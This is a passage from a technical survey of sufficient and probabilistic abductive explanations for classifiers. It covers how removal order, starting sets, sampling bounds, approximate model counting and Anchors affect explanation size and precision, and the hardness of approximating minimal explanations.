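It also identifies a type of tree for which both problems are easy. A tree's *split number* is the largest number of features that the subtree rooted at any one node shares with the rest of the tree. If this number stays below a fixed limit, a program can work up from the leaves, recording at each node the best precision achievable for every number of kept features and every choice among the shared ones. This gives a minimum-size set in polynomial time, and a minimum-size set is always subset-minimal.

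For example, a loan tree that tests income, then guarantor, then debt has a split number of 0, because no feature appears twice. The 56-path tree has a split number of 9, because both branches below its first test use all nine remaining features. The features to keep therefore can't be chosen separately for each branch.

### Checking a result with a solver

This problem is hard in theory but may still be manageable in practice. Izza and colleagues describe how to use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, to check whether a greedy result on a decision tree is subset-minimal.

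For each feature j, there is a yes/no variable uⱼ, which is true if the feature is free. The number of points on a path is a product with one factor per feature, as in the counting method for trees. Each factor now depends on uⱼ: it has one value if the feature is free and another if it is fixed. To check a set S, the solver looks for values of the variables that meet three conditions:

- The points on paths to the instance's class make up at least a share T of the points on all paths.
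- Every feature outside S is free.
- At least one feature in S is free.

If the solver finds a solution, the features still fixed form a smaller T-sufficient set. If it proves no solution exists, S is subset-minimal.

In the loan example with S = {1, 3} and T = 0.75, feature 2 has to be free. The solver can also free feature 1, because {3} has a precision of 3/4, which meets the threshold. The solver therefore finds a solution, so {1, 3} fails the check.

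In the ten-feature example at T = 0.9, the solver could free six features at once. Of the 64 agreeing points, 58 are in the instance's class, and the threshold requires 57.6. A greedy program can't find this solution because it would have to pass through sets that fall below the threshold, which the solver doesn't have to check.

A program can also use the check to improve a result, by replacing S with the smaller set that the solver found and checking again until there is no solution. Each round removes at least one feature, so m features require at most m + 1 checks. Each check may still take exponential time, as expected from the hardness results. But on the decision trees that Izza and colleagues tested, nearly all of the greedy results were subset-minimal.

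One way to find a minimum-size set is to keep the precision condition and have the solver maximize the number of freed features. Multiplying variables can slow a solver down, so a longer version of the constraints uses only addition. Arenas and colleagues instead translate the minimum-size problem into purely logical constraints for a SAT solver, which handles only true/false variables. With yes/no features, each path contributes either no points or a power of two, so logical circuits can add the counts in binary and compare the total with the threshold.

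All of these constraints rely on a short formula for the number of points on each path. A large neural network has no list of paths, so a solver would need a separate model count for every selection of features it considered, which Izza and colleagues regard as impractical. For these networks, a program can test single removals, but it usually has no practical way to check whether removing several features together would give a shorter explanation.

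## How much do the removal order and the starting set matter?

Two deletion passes can use the same classifier, instance and threshold and still return explanations with no feature in common. Izza and colleagues give an example in their paper on locally minimal explanations. It is a small decision tree over three features, which have four, five and four possible values. For the instance they chose, the precisions are as follows (their table omits the last row, which follows from the tree):

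| Features kept | Precision |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| {1, 3} | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| {2, 3} | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| {1} | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| {2} | 9/16 ≈ 0.56 |
| {3} | 14/20 = 0.7 |
| none | 44/80 = 0.55 |

With T = 0.7 and the order 3, 2, 1, the pass goes like this:

1. Without feature 3, the set {1, 2} has a precision of 0.75. Feature 3 goes.
2. Without feature 2, the set {1} has a precision of 0.6. Feature 2 stays.
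3. Without feature 1, the set {2} has a precision of 0.56. Feature 1 stays.

The result is {1, 2}. In the order 1, 2, 3, the same procedure ends elsewhere:

1. Without feature 1, the set {2, 3} has a precision of 0.75. Feature 1 goes.
2. Without feature 2, the set {3} has a precision of exactly 0.7. Feature 2 goes.
3. Without feature 3, the precision is 0.55. Feature 3 stays.

Now the result is {3}. Four of the six orders return {3}, and the two that begin with feature 3 return {1, 2}. Both results are subset-minimal, so repeating the pass or checking with a solver would not shorten {1, 2}. The longer result occurs only because feature 3 is tested first, when features 1 and 2 are both still present and together meet the precision threshold without it.

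### When the order is the whole story

In that example, one can at least argue that {3} is the better answer because it is shorter. Sometimes there is no such argument. Suppose that a classifier takes a majority vote of five yes/no features, and that all five are "yes" for the instance. The precision of a set then depends only on its size:

- With three or more features fixed at "yes", the majority is certain and the precision is 1.
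- With two fixed, the vote fails only if the other three are all "no", so the precision is 7/8 = 0.875.
- With one fixed, at least two of the other four must be "yes". This happens in 11 of 16 cases, so the precision is 11/16, or about 0.69.

With T = 0.85, a pass in column order drops features 1 and 2 without lowering precision, drops feature 3 because the resulting precision, 0.875, is still above T, and returns {4, 5}. All five features matter equally, but a reader could easily conclude from this result that features 4 and 5 drove the decision. Every order returns whichever two features come last, so each of the ten possible pairs is the answer for some order.

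The number of possible answers grows quickly with the number of features. With 21 features voting, any 11 of them form an abductive explanation, which makes 352,716 explanations. At T = 0.95, any seven features are enough (precision is about 0.971, against 0.941 for six), which leaves 116,280 equally good answers. Bassan and colleagues use the same majority function to prove that a classifier with n features can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n subset-minimal sets. Their theorem is about precision averaged over all instances, but the proof builds on an earlier result that a single decision can have this many exact explanations. The majority vote is the worst case, because Sperner's theorem limits how many sets there can be if none contains another. With 21 features, no classifier can have more than 352,716 subset-minimal sets for one decision, whatever the threshold.

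### Which minimal sets can a pass reach?

At T = 1, every abductive explanation is the output of some order, so a user could in principle find them all by trying different orders. The pass returns a particular explanation A if it tests the features outside A first. It drops all of them, because each removal leaves a set that still contains A, and sufficiency is monotone, so any set containing A is sufficient. It then keeps every feature in A, because removing any of them would leave an insufficient set.

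Below 1, this is no longer true. Consider a classifier in which features 1 and 2 have the values 1 to 4, and feature 3 is "yes" or "no". The instance is (1, 1, yes), and these rules determine which points share its class:

- If feature 3 is "yes", all 16 combinations of features 1 and 2 do, except (1, 2) and (2, 1).
- If feature 3 is "no", only the combination (1, 1) does.

| Features kept | Points that agree | In the instance's class | Precision |
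|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1, 3} or {2, 3} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {3} | 16 | 14 | 0.875 |
| {1} or {2} | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| none | 32 | 15 | 0.47 |

At T = 0.8, the subset-minimal sets are {1, 2} and {3}. A pass that starts from all features can't reach {3}, because it would have to go through {1, 3} or {2, 3}, and both fall below the threshold. All six removal orders return {1, 2}, so trying every order wouldn't show that one feature is enough.

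Some removal order reaches a given subset-minimal set exactly when the starting set can be shrunk to it one feature at a time, with every set along the way T-sufficient. This is always possible for the monotone classifiers described earlier, such as the loan classifier. The pass reaches the target set by first dropping the features whose values count against the decision, then the other features outside the target set.

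### Where to start

The starting set limits the result, because a deletion pass never adds a feature. Programs have used four kinds:

- all features;
- for a decision tree, the features on the instance's path;
- one abductive explanation;
- the union of all abductive explanations for the instance.

Starting from an abductive explanation saves time, because the pass has fewer features to test, and it can also improve the result. In the loan example with T = 0.75 and the order 1, 2, 3, a pass over all features stopped at {1, 3}. A pass that starts from {1, 3} returns {3}, because the set no longer includes the debt when the pass tests the guarantor. For any monotone classifier, an abductive explanation contains no feature whose value counts against the decision, so a single pass from it ends at a subset-minimal set.

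A pass that starts from an abductive explanation can never return features outside it. Izza and colleagues justify leaving those features out because they don't contribute to the decision. Fixing them adds nothing to a set that is already sufficient, but they may still be informative without that set. In the 32-point example, {1, 2} is the only abductive explanation. At T = 0.75, a pass over all features in the order 1, 2, 3 drops features 1 and 2 and returns {3}, with a precision of 0.875. If it starts from {1, 2}, it can't drop anything. Starting from the union of all abductive explanations doesn't help, because there is only one. Starting from a tree path may not help either, because a tree that tests feature 1 and then feature 2 classifies the instance without testing feature 3. In their paper on probabilistic abductive explanations, Izza and colleagues acknowledge that some locally minimal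 sets are not contained in any abductive explanation.

The experiments in the paper on locally minimal explanations allow a rough comparison between starting from a single abductive explanation and starting from the union of all of them. The experiments used random forests (groups of decision trees that vote) on 17 datasets, with T = 0.95. On 14 datasets, the average lengths of the resulting explanations differed by at most 0.3 features. On the other three, starting from the union led to longer explanations, most clearly on *twonorm*, where they averaged 8.1 features against 4.4.

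The two runs also used different removal orders, so the starting set isn't the only possible cause of these differences. The reported union sizes need some caution too, because they are all whole numbers although they are supposed to be averages. For one dataset, the union is also smaller than the average single explanation, which should be impossible for the same instances.

Izza and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven small neural networks that tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, with T = 0.99. The explanations were again of similar length for most networks, but they note that these did not consist of the same pixels. Starting from the union also took longer, averaging about 261 seconds per explanation instead of 146.

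### Rules for choosing the order

Most ordering rules are meant to remove the least important features first, so that the allowed error covers many small losses in precision instead of one large one. The most direct rule measures how much each removal would lower precision and starts with the smallest loss. A program can rank the features once at the start or re-rank them after every removal, as in the greedy procedure by Bassan and colleagues.

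Ranking the features again after a removal can change the result when features can stand in for each other. Suppose that a classifier accepts an input if at least one of features 1 and 2 is "yes" and neither of features 3 and 4, which are digits from 0 to 9, is 0. The instance is (yes, yes, 5, 5), and T = 0.75. At the start, removing either feature 1 or feature 2 leaves the precision unchanged, while removing either digit lowers it by 0.1. A program that ranks only once drops features 1 and 2, which brings the precision down to exactly 0.75, and then has to keep both digits. Once feature 1 is gone, though, dropping feature 2 would lower the precision by 0.25, so a program that ranks again drops the digits instead. It returns {2}, which is shorter than {3, 4} and has a higher precision of 0.81.

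Ranking once from the full set is especially crude for yes/no features. When only one such feature is free, the precision is either 1 or 1/2, so the ranking has only two levels and the method needs another way to break ties. In the five-feature vote, ranking again doesn't break the ties, because the features remain interchangeable.

Removing the feature that lowers precision the least can also lead to a larger explanation. In the 32-point example, removing feature 3 first does not lower precision, so both versions of the rule begin with it. At T = 0.75 they end at {1, 2}, while trying to remove the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives the smaller set {3}.

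For naive Bayes classifiers, Izza and colleagues use the weights instead of precision to order the features. They compute how far the total could fall if a feature changed to its least favourable value, and test the features with the smallest possible fall first. In preliminary experiments, testing features in their listed order produced longer explanations. In the radio-station example, testing the smallest fall first also gives a more precise explanation. Station 2 can lower the total by 5.90, and stations 1 and 5 by 6.43 each, so a pass from {1, 2, 5} tests station 2 first. At T = 0.75, it returns {1, 5}, with a precision of 0.875. The order 1, 2, 5 gives {2, 5}, which is equally short but has a precision of only 0.75.

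Another rule tests features in order of *formal feature attribution*, lowest first. A feature's score is the share of the instance's abductive explanations that contain it. Computing the scores can be slow because an instance may have many explanations. On a German credit dataset with 21 features, collecting them took 156 seconds per instance on average, while finding a single explanation took 0.36 seconds. The scores may also tie. For the university applicant described earlier, each of the four features occurs in two of the three explanations, so all four score 2/3. More seriously, the scores measure a feature's role in exact explanations, which may differ from its role in approximate ones. Feature 3 in the 32-point example has a score of 0, yet it is enough by itself at T = 0.8.

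### Sensitivity rankings for neural networks

Order matters for exact explanations too, and most of the work on neural networks concerns these. In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) run a deletion pass over the pixels of an image. At each step, a solver checks whether the network's decision stays the same under every change of limited size to the free pixels. They observe that the order can significantly affect the size and shape of the explanation, and they rank pixels by how sensitive the network's confidence is to each one. Their program measures this sensitivity by setting a pixel to zero or inverting it.

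The follow-up system, VeriX+, ranks pixels by a measure closer to what the solver checks. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) varies one pixel at a time within the permitted range and computes a lower bound on the network's score for the predicted class. Pixels with a high bound are probably irrelevant, so the pass tests them first. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) ranks pixels by the worst-case difference between the scores of the predicted class and its rivals, which is closer still to the solver's test because the decision changes only when a rival class outscores the predicted one.

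On images of handwritten digits, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares going through the pixels in order with ranking them by sensitivity or by Shapley values (the scores behind SHAP). Going through the pixels in order gave larger explanations.

VeriX+ can also test pixels in batches, which saves time without changing the result as long as the test is monotone. Precision is not monotone, so under a precision threshold the choice of batches can change the explanation, as it can with QuickXplain.

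*FAME* (2026) objects that all such rankings are circular, because a good order requires knowing which features are important, and this is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. The guarantee still holds, since the program tests every removal. But if the program tests features with low SHAP scores first, those with high scores are more likely to survive, so a formal explanation that agrees with the SHAP scores is weak evidence that the scores were right.

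### What a user should be told

Whoever sets the removal order can influence which features appear in the explanation. Suppose the five features in the majority vote come from a job application, and feature 1 records whether the applicant is under 40. This feature never appears if the pass tests it first and always appears if the pass tests it last. In a random order, it would appear two times out of five. All of these explanations have the same length and precision, so a reader couldn't detect the choice of order from either number.

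The same freedom has legitimate uses. A bank might prefer explanations built from features that an applicant can change, and could test the others first. At T = 1, the order is a strict priority list of features to avoid. The pass drops each feature in turn if some abductive explanation omits both that feature and all those already dropped. Below 1, the order is only a loose preference. In the 32-point example at T = 0.8, a pass that tests feature 1 first keeps it, although the explanation {3} does not contain it.

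An explanation should therefore come with the order and the starting set that produced it, and the reason for choosing them. If the program is deterministic, as VeriX is, repeating the pass with the same settings gives the same explanation. Running it with twenty random orders, for example, takes twenty times as much computation but shows how often each feature survives. For the five-feature vote, each feature would survive in about 40% of the runs, which is far more informative about the classifier than the single explanation {4, 5}.

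At T = 1, a program can also find the unavoidable features, those that belong to every abductive explanation, with one test per feature. A feature is unavoidable exactly when removing it alone from the full set breaks sufficiency. For the loan applicant, the guarantor and the stable income are both unavoidable. Below 1, the test can wrongly report a feature as unavoidable. At T = 0.8 in the 32-point example, it would report features 1 and 2, and every removal order would keep both, even though feature 3 alone meets the threshold.

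## What is guaranteed when precision is only estimated?

For random forests and neural networks, Izza and colleagues estimate precision by random sampling or approximate model counting. In both cases the user chooses a tolerance ε, which is how far an estimate may be off, and a failure probability α, which is how often it may be off by more.

### Random sampling

To estimate the precision of a set S, the program draws N random inputs that agree with the instance on S and computes the share that the classifier assigns to the instance's class. This needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works for any classifier.

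Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance of a bad estimate:

probability that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2ε²N)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for N gives N ≥ ln(2/α) ÷ (2ε²). With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, that is 738 samples, however large the feature space is.

A pass over m features makes m estimates, and a bad one at any point could spoil the result. If each estimate fails with probability at most α/m, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most m × α/m = α. The program therefore uses α/m in place of α:

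N ≥ ln(2m/α) ÷ (2ε²)

For m = 20 and α = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 800 ≈ 6.685, which gives these sample sizes:

| Tolerance ε | Samples per test | Samples for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,337 | 26,740 |
| 0.02 | 8,356 | 167,120 |
| 0.01 | 33,424 | 668,480 |

The number of samples per test, N, grows only logarithmically with the number of features, m. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.05, each test needs 2,120 samples. Halving the tolerance ε quadruples N.

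Hoeffding's inequality is also looser than necessary here, because it holds for any precision, while estimates of a precision near 1 vary much less than estimates of one near 1/2. A tighter bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily two probabilities can be distinguished from samples. With T = 0.95, 20 tests and a total failure probability of 0.05, this bound shows that 359 samples per test are enough to prevent the program from accepting a set whose precision is 0.90 or less. To rule out sets with a precision of 0.94 or less, about 6,400 samples per test are enough.

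### Why each test needs fresh samples

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a set chosen independently of the samples. In a deletion pass, the results of earlier tests determine which set is tested next. The inequality still applies if the program draws new samples for every test, because the set is already fixed and the new samples don't depend on the earlier results. The algorithm in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) also tests random sets, so the proof relies on separate, independent samples for each test.

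If every test reuses one pool of random points, overwriting the kept features with the instance's values, the pool may happen to contain too few exceptions to some set. The pass then tends to move towards that set, and testing it on the same pool won't reveal that its precision was overestimated.

One can fix this by making the pool large enough for every set the pass might test. With 20 features in a fixed order, there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 such sets. Replacing m with this number gives a pool of 3,511 points for ε = 0.05. The classifier must still process the overwritten points again at every test, so the pass needs 70,220 classifications, compared with 26,740 with fresh samples.

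Reusing samples is safe when the program fixes the sets in advance. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026), which explains neural networks that plan delivery routes, ranks the customers by importance before the tests begin. It then tests the top customer, the top two, and so on up to the top 25, until hiding the remaining customers rarely changes the network's choice. Only the stopping point depends on the samples, so dividing α among the 25 sets is enough.

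With ε = α = 0.2, the formula gives 70 samples per test. Afifi uses ε both for the share of exceptions allowed and for the tolerance of the estimate. The method accepts a set when its estimated precision is above 0.8, but that estimate may be 0.2 too high, so the guaranteed precision is only 0.6.

### What follows from good estimates

With probability at least 1 − α, every estimate in the pass is within ε of the true precision. The program removes a feature only if the estimate for the remaining set is at least T, so the true precision of that set is at least T − ε. The pass returns the last set it accepted, or the starting set if it removed nothing. Therefore:

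with probability at least 1 − α, the returned set has a precision of at least T − ε

With T = 0.95 and ε = α = 0.05, the program is guaranteed to return an explanation with a precision of at least 0.90 in at least 95% of runs. A precision of 0.90 means that 90% of the inputs that agree with the explanation get the same prediction as the input being explained.

To guarantee a precision of at least T, the program must require an estimate of at least T + ε. Subercaseaux and colleagues recommend this kind of margin when a model's owner has promised a customer a certain precision, since falling short could be misleading and lead to legal trouble. At T = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the estimate would have to be 1, so a single exception among 1,337 samples would block the removal of a feature. A smaller ε avoids this but requires more samples.

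The margin can also make the explanation longer. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for some linear models, even a slight increase in the threshold multiplies the size of the smallest explanation by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the explanation is minimal or that repeated runs return the same one. The majority vote of five features shows both problems. Fixing three features at "yes" gives a precision of 1, and fixing two gives 7/8. Suppose T is exactly 7/8 and the program tests the features in the order 1 to 5. Features 1 and 2 are removed in every run, because every sample agrees with the instance's class. Removing feature 3 would leave a precision of exactly T, so the estimate falls below T in about half of all runs, and feature 3 stays. The same can then happen with feature 4, and with feature 5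 if feature 4 also stays.

| Returned set | Approximate share of runs | True precision |
|---|---|---|
| {4, 5} | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| {3, 5} | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| {3, 4} | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 1/8 | 1 |

All four results satisfy the guarantee, although {3, 4, 5} contains a feature that could be removed. A threshold this close to a true precision is the worst case. At T = 0.85, with 1,060 samples (the number the formula gives for five features and ε = 0.05), the estimate for a pair of features would fall below T in fewer than 1% of runs.

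Izza and colleagues call their algorithm's output locally minimal, but the probability they state applies only to its precision. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing gives an approximate form of local minimality. If all the estimates are good, removing any single feature from the final set would leave a precision below T + ε. With 20 features, this takes at most 210 tests, which raises the sample size per test only from 1,337 to 1,808.

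Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the choice of seed is as arbitrary as the choice of removal order. In Izza and colleagues' programs, the order can come from sampling, so two runs may also test the features in different orders.

A user who wants to know the final set's precision, not just that it passed, can have the program test the set again. Because the set is now fixed, 738 fresh samples are enough to estimate its precision to within 0.05 with probability at least 95%.

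### Approximate model counting

The other estimator needs the classifier as a formula. For a random forest, the formula describes the paths of each tree and requires the instance's class to win the vote. For a binarized neural network, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1, each neuron becomes a condition that a weighted sum reaches a certain value. The five-feature vote is about the simplest example:

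x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≥ 3

To test {4, 5}, the program adds x₄ = 1 and x₅ = 1 to the formula. Seven of the eight settings of the other features then satisfy it, so the precision is 7/8.

For large formulas, Izza and colleagues use ApproxMC, a program that estimates the number of solutions without listing them all. It goes back to *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe the current method, which works roughly as follows:

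1. Choose a random subset of the yes/no variables and require the number of "yes" values among them to be even, or odd. On average, half of the solutions meet this condition.
2. Add more conditions of this kind until few enough solutions remain for a solver to list.
3. Double the number of remaining solutions once for each condition. If 63 solutions remain after four conditions, the estimate is 63 × 16 = 1,008.
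4. Repeat with new random conditions and take the median of the estimates.

Each estimate is more likely than not to be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. The median can fall outside that range only if at least half of the estimates do, so with enough repetitions it is within the range with probability at least 1 − α. The program then divides the median by the number of points that agree with the instance. It knows this number exactly, so the same guarantee applies to the precision.

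Izza and colleagues consider this multiplicative guarantee stronger than the additive one from sampling. It is stronger when precision is low. If the true precision is 0.001, an estimate within a factor of 1.05 is very informative, while an estimate within 0.05 is almost useless. When precision is near 1, the two guarantees hardly differ. At T = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, sampling guarantees a precision of at least 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94, and model counting guarantees at least 0.99 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.943. Both methods therefore allow about six exceptions in a hundred, although the user wanted at most one.

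The multiplicative guarantee would be much more useful if the program counted the exceptions instead of the points in the instance's class. At T = 0.99, it would accept a set if the estimated error were at most 0.01. With a factor of 1.05, the true error would be at most 0.0105, so the precision would be at least 0.9895.

Counting the exceptions to within a factor of 1.5 would be enough to guarantee a precision of 0.985, because 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015. Counting the points in the instance's class instead would require a factor of about 1.005. By Tan and colleagues' formula, the solver might then have to list up to nearly 390,000 solutions per round, instead of up to 118.

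Izza and colleagues used sampling for random forests at T = 0.95 and ApproxMC for binarized networks at T = 0.99, after preliminary experiments in which the two methods gave similar results up to T = 0.97. With the sharper bound for sampling, a high threshold is a weaker reason to switch to ApproxMC. For 20 tests at T = 0.99, about 6,250 samples per test are enough to rule out sets with a precision of 0.985 or less, while Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 130,000.

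Both guarantees also assume that the software is correct. Tan and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof of ApproxMC's guarantee and built a checker for individual runs. In the process, they found a bug in the underlying solver, a slight bias in the random bits, an infinite loop that certain seeds could trigger, and minor flaws in the original analysis. Their checker fully certified 84.7% of the runs that had produced a certificate, within the counter's time and memory limits.

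### Anchors

The best-known method with a precision threshold adds features instead of removing them. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds conditions that the instance meets. A condition can fix a value or give a range, such as an age between 28 and 37. A rule is an *anchor* if its precision is at least T, which the paper sets to 0.95.

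For the loan applicant, the simplest version of the search first compares the guarantor (precision 1/2), the debt (1/4) and the stable income (3/4). It chooses the stable income, which is not precise enough, and then tries adding each of the other two. Adding the guarantor raises the precision to 1, so the search stops with "guarantor and stable income", the same rule as the exact explanation.

The method must find the best candidate in each round. Most candidates are clearly worse than the leader, so testing all of them equally often would waste samples. The method therefore uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for choosing among options with unknown success rates. KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision and repeatedly samples the leader, which has the highest estimate, and the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit exceeds the leader's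 lower limit by no more than a tolerance of 0.1.

The program then checks whether the chosen rule is an anchor by drawing samples until the whole interval lies above or below T. If the rule's precision is very close to T, this can take a very large number of samples, so a practical program needs to limit how many it draws.

A greedy search can't undo a bad choice, so the full method uses a *beam search*, which keeps the ten best rules in each round. Among the anchors it finds, it returns the one with the highest *coverage*, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), which analyses Anchors on text, the default implementation selects the shortest rule instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more.

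Adding features avoids some of the problems described earlier. In the ten-feature example at T = 0.9, the empty rule already has a precision of 0.99, so adding stops there, while a deletion pass keeps all ten features. But adding has other problems. Suppose the class depends only on whether features 1 and 2 are equal, and the classifier has many other yes/no features. Each feature alone then has a precision of 1/2, so a greedy search can't distinguish features 1 and 2 from the rest and may add irrelevant features first. A deletion pass drops all the irrelevant features and returns {1, 2}.

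### What the guarantee of Anchors covers

The guarantee has two parts, each with a failure probability of 0.05. When KL-LUCB chooses a rule, the rule's true precision is within 0.1 of the best candidate's. When the program accepts an anchor, the anchor's true precision is at least T. This bound is T rather than T − ε because the program compares T with the lower end of the interval, not with the estimate.

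Ribeiro and colleagues state the guarantee for the choice of rule for each step separately, and their algorithm uses the same failure probability in every round. For the guarantee to hold across a whole search with 95% probability, the program would have to divide the 5% failure probability among the rounds, as the deletion pass divides α among its tests. The guarantee also doesn't extend to coverage or length, so there may be a shorter anchor or one that applies to more inputs.

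The method estimates precision over the distribution it samples from, which is usually not uniform. For tables, Anchors keeps the values named in the rule and takes the rest of the row from a validation dataset. For text, it replaces the other words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, it keeps some regions and lays another image over the rest. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 may therefore have a quite different precision under the uniform count used by Izza and colleagues.

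For text, the result depends on whether the samples can be longer than the original. Anchors keeps the length fixed, so a rule containing every word always passes the threshold. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, consider explanations that must also hold for longer texts. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even a rule containing the whole review doesn't guarantee the positive class. The paper derives upper limits on the precision any method could reach in such cases.

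Anchors for different inputs can also contradict each other. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely because each anchor is so precise. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeats their setup with three datasets and four model types and reports overlapping anchors with opposite predictions in every case.

A precision threshold T below 1 allows rules that predict different classes to overlap. Suppose two such rules each apply to 100 equally likely inputs and share five of them. Each shared input is an exception to at least one of the rules, but if there are no other exceptions, both rules still have a precision of at least 0.95. With T = 1, they could not overlap. In the experiments in *ReasonX* (2026), however, a stricter threshold gave longer anchors that applied to fewer inputs.

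*MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules from earlier explanations. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a constraint solver to look for the rule with the fewest errors on a set of samples, among all rules up to a chosen length. A single set of samples is enough because the guarantee covers all these rules at once. But the guarantee only limits the average error over randomly chosen instances, so the explanation for a particular applicant may still be much less precise.

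## How far from the best explanation can a greedy one be?

A deletion pass guarantees that its result meets the threshold T, but not that the result is short. To say how far it is from the best explanation, one has to decide what "best" means, and there are two natural versions:

- *Fewest features:* given T, find a T-sufficient set with as few features as possible.
- *Least error:* given a size limit k, find a set of at most k features with the lowest possible error.

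A program that could solve either problem exactly could also solve the other, because both reduce to deciding whether some set of at most k features has a precision of at least T. Their approximate versions differ, because an approximate answer may be too long in the first problem and too imprecise in the second.

### Fewest features for a given threshold

A subset-minimal set can be far longer than necessary. Suppose a classifier with ten yes/no features answers "yes" if feature 1 is "yes" or if features 2 to 10 all are, and the instance has "yes" everywhere. Feature 1 alone is enough. With T = 0.95, a pass in the order 1 to 10 drops feature 1, because the other nine still guarantee the answer. Dropping any one of those nine as well would lower the precision to 3/4, because the answer would be "no" whenever both free features were "no". The pass therefore returns nine features instead of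 one. The nine are subset-minimal because no smaller subset of them meets the threshold. The same happens at T = 1.

A different order would give {1} here, but no fast algorithm can avoid the problem for all classifiers if P ≠ NP. Wäldchen and colleagues prove this for classifiers written as logical formulas or circuits. They show that, for 1/2 ≤ T < 1, deciding whether a T-sufficient set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. An algorithm has to search through the sets and count the exceptions to each one. Sampling makes the counting easier, but the search remains hard. With d features, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of d^(1−r) of the smallest size, for any r above 0, unless P = NP. Returning all the features is already within a factor of d, so almost no better guarantee is possible. The result holds even if the algorithm's set only has to meet a lower threshold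 than the set it is compared with.

The proof turns the satisfiability problem into a classifier. This problem, the standard example of a hard one, asks whether any setting of a formula's true/false variables makes the formula true. For example, given a formula with ten variables, the proof replaces each variable with eight new features joined by "and". The classifier answers "yes" if the resulting formula is true or if 10,002 further features are all "yes". The instance has "yes" for every feature, so the classifier answers "yes".

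- If some setting makes the formula true, fix the eight features behind each variable that is true in this setting, and leave everything else free. Eight free features are all "yes" only once in 256 times, so every other variable comes out false with a probability of at least 1 − 10/256, or about 0.96. At most 80 features therefore give a precision of at least 0.96.
- If no setting makes the formula true, the answer is "yes" only when all 10,002 further features are. Any set of up to 10,000 features leaves at least two of these free, so its precision is at most 1/4.

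An algorithm that came within a factor of 100 of the smallest size at T = 0.95 could tell these cases apart and so solve the puzzle. A puzzle with ten variables can also be solved by trying all 1,024 settings, but the construction works equally well for formulas with thousands of variables.

It doesn't work for decision trees, where satisfiability is easy: one looks for a path that ends in "yes". Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, starts instead from a puzzle in which each clause needs exactly one true variable. The proof builds a tree in which a solvable puzzle allows slightly higher precision than an unsolvable one, and widens this small gap by running many independent copies of the tree one after another. The copies make the tree very large, so the result needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that satisfiability can't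 be solved even in quasi-polynomial time (such as n^(log n)). Under this assumption, for every r above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these two situations for a tree with n features:

- Some set of at most n^r features has a precision of at least 1 − r.
- No set of fewer than n − n^r features has a precision of even r.

For example, if r = 1/4 and n = 10,000, ten features give a precision of 0.75 in the first situation, but even a precision of 0.25 requires at least 9,990 features in the second. Subercaseaux and colleagues point out that allowing T to vary slightly therefore doesn't make the problem easier for trees.

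The theorem also limits how well the least-error problem can be approximated. With r = 0.01 and a size limit of n^0.01, no fast algorithm can tell whether the lowest possible error is below 1% or above 99%. So no fast algorithm can achieve a constant factor for all trees, and any guarantee has to depend on some further property of the classifier.

### Counting mistakes instead of measuring error

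Bounia and Koriche (2023), in *Approximating Probabilistic Explanations via Supermodular Minimization*, propose such a property for classifiers with yes/no features. They start from a sufficient set I, ideally an abductive explanation, and look for the subset of I with the least error among those with at most k features. Their idea is to work with the number of exceptions, which they call mistakes, instead of the share. Write μ(S) for the number of points that agree with the instance on S but belong to the other class. With d features in total,

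error(S) = μ(S) ÷ 2^(d − |S|)

where |S| is the number of features in S. In their example, the class is 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 0 or if all three features are 1, and the instance is (1, 1, 1):

| Features kept | Points that agree | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |
| {1} or {2} | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| {3} | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| any two | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

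Adding feature 1 to the empty set raises the error from 0.625 to 0.75, and then adding feature 2 lowers it to 0.5. The number of mistakes is better behaved in two ways.

The number of mistakes among the points that agree with the fixed features is *non-increasing*, meaning that it never rises when features are added. Fixing another feature can only exclude points, some of which may be mistakes.

It is also *supermodular*: removing a feature from a set adds at least as many mistakes as removing it from any larger set. In symbols, if A is a subset of B and i is in A, then

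μ(A without i) − μ(A) ≥ μ(B without i) − μ(B)

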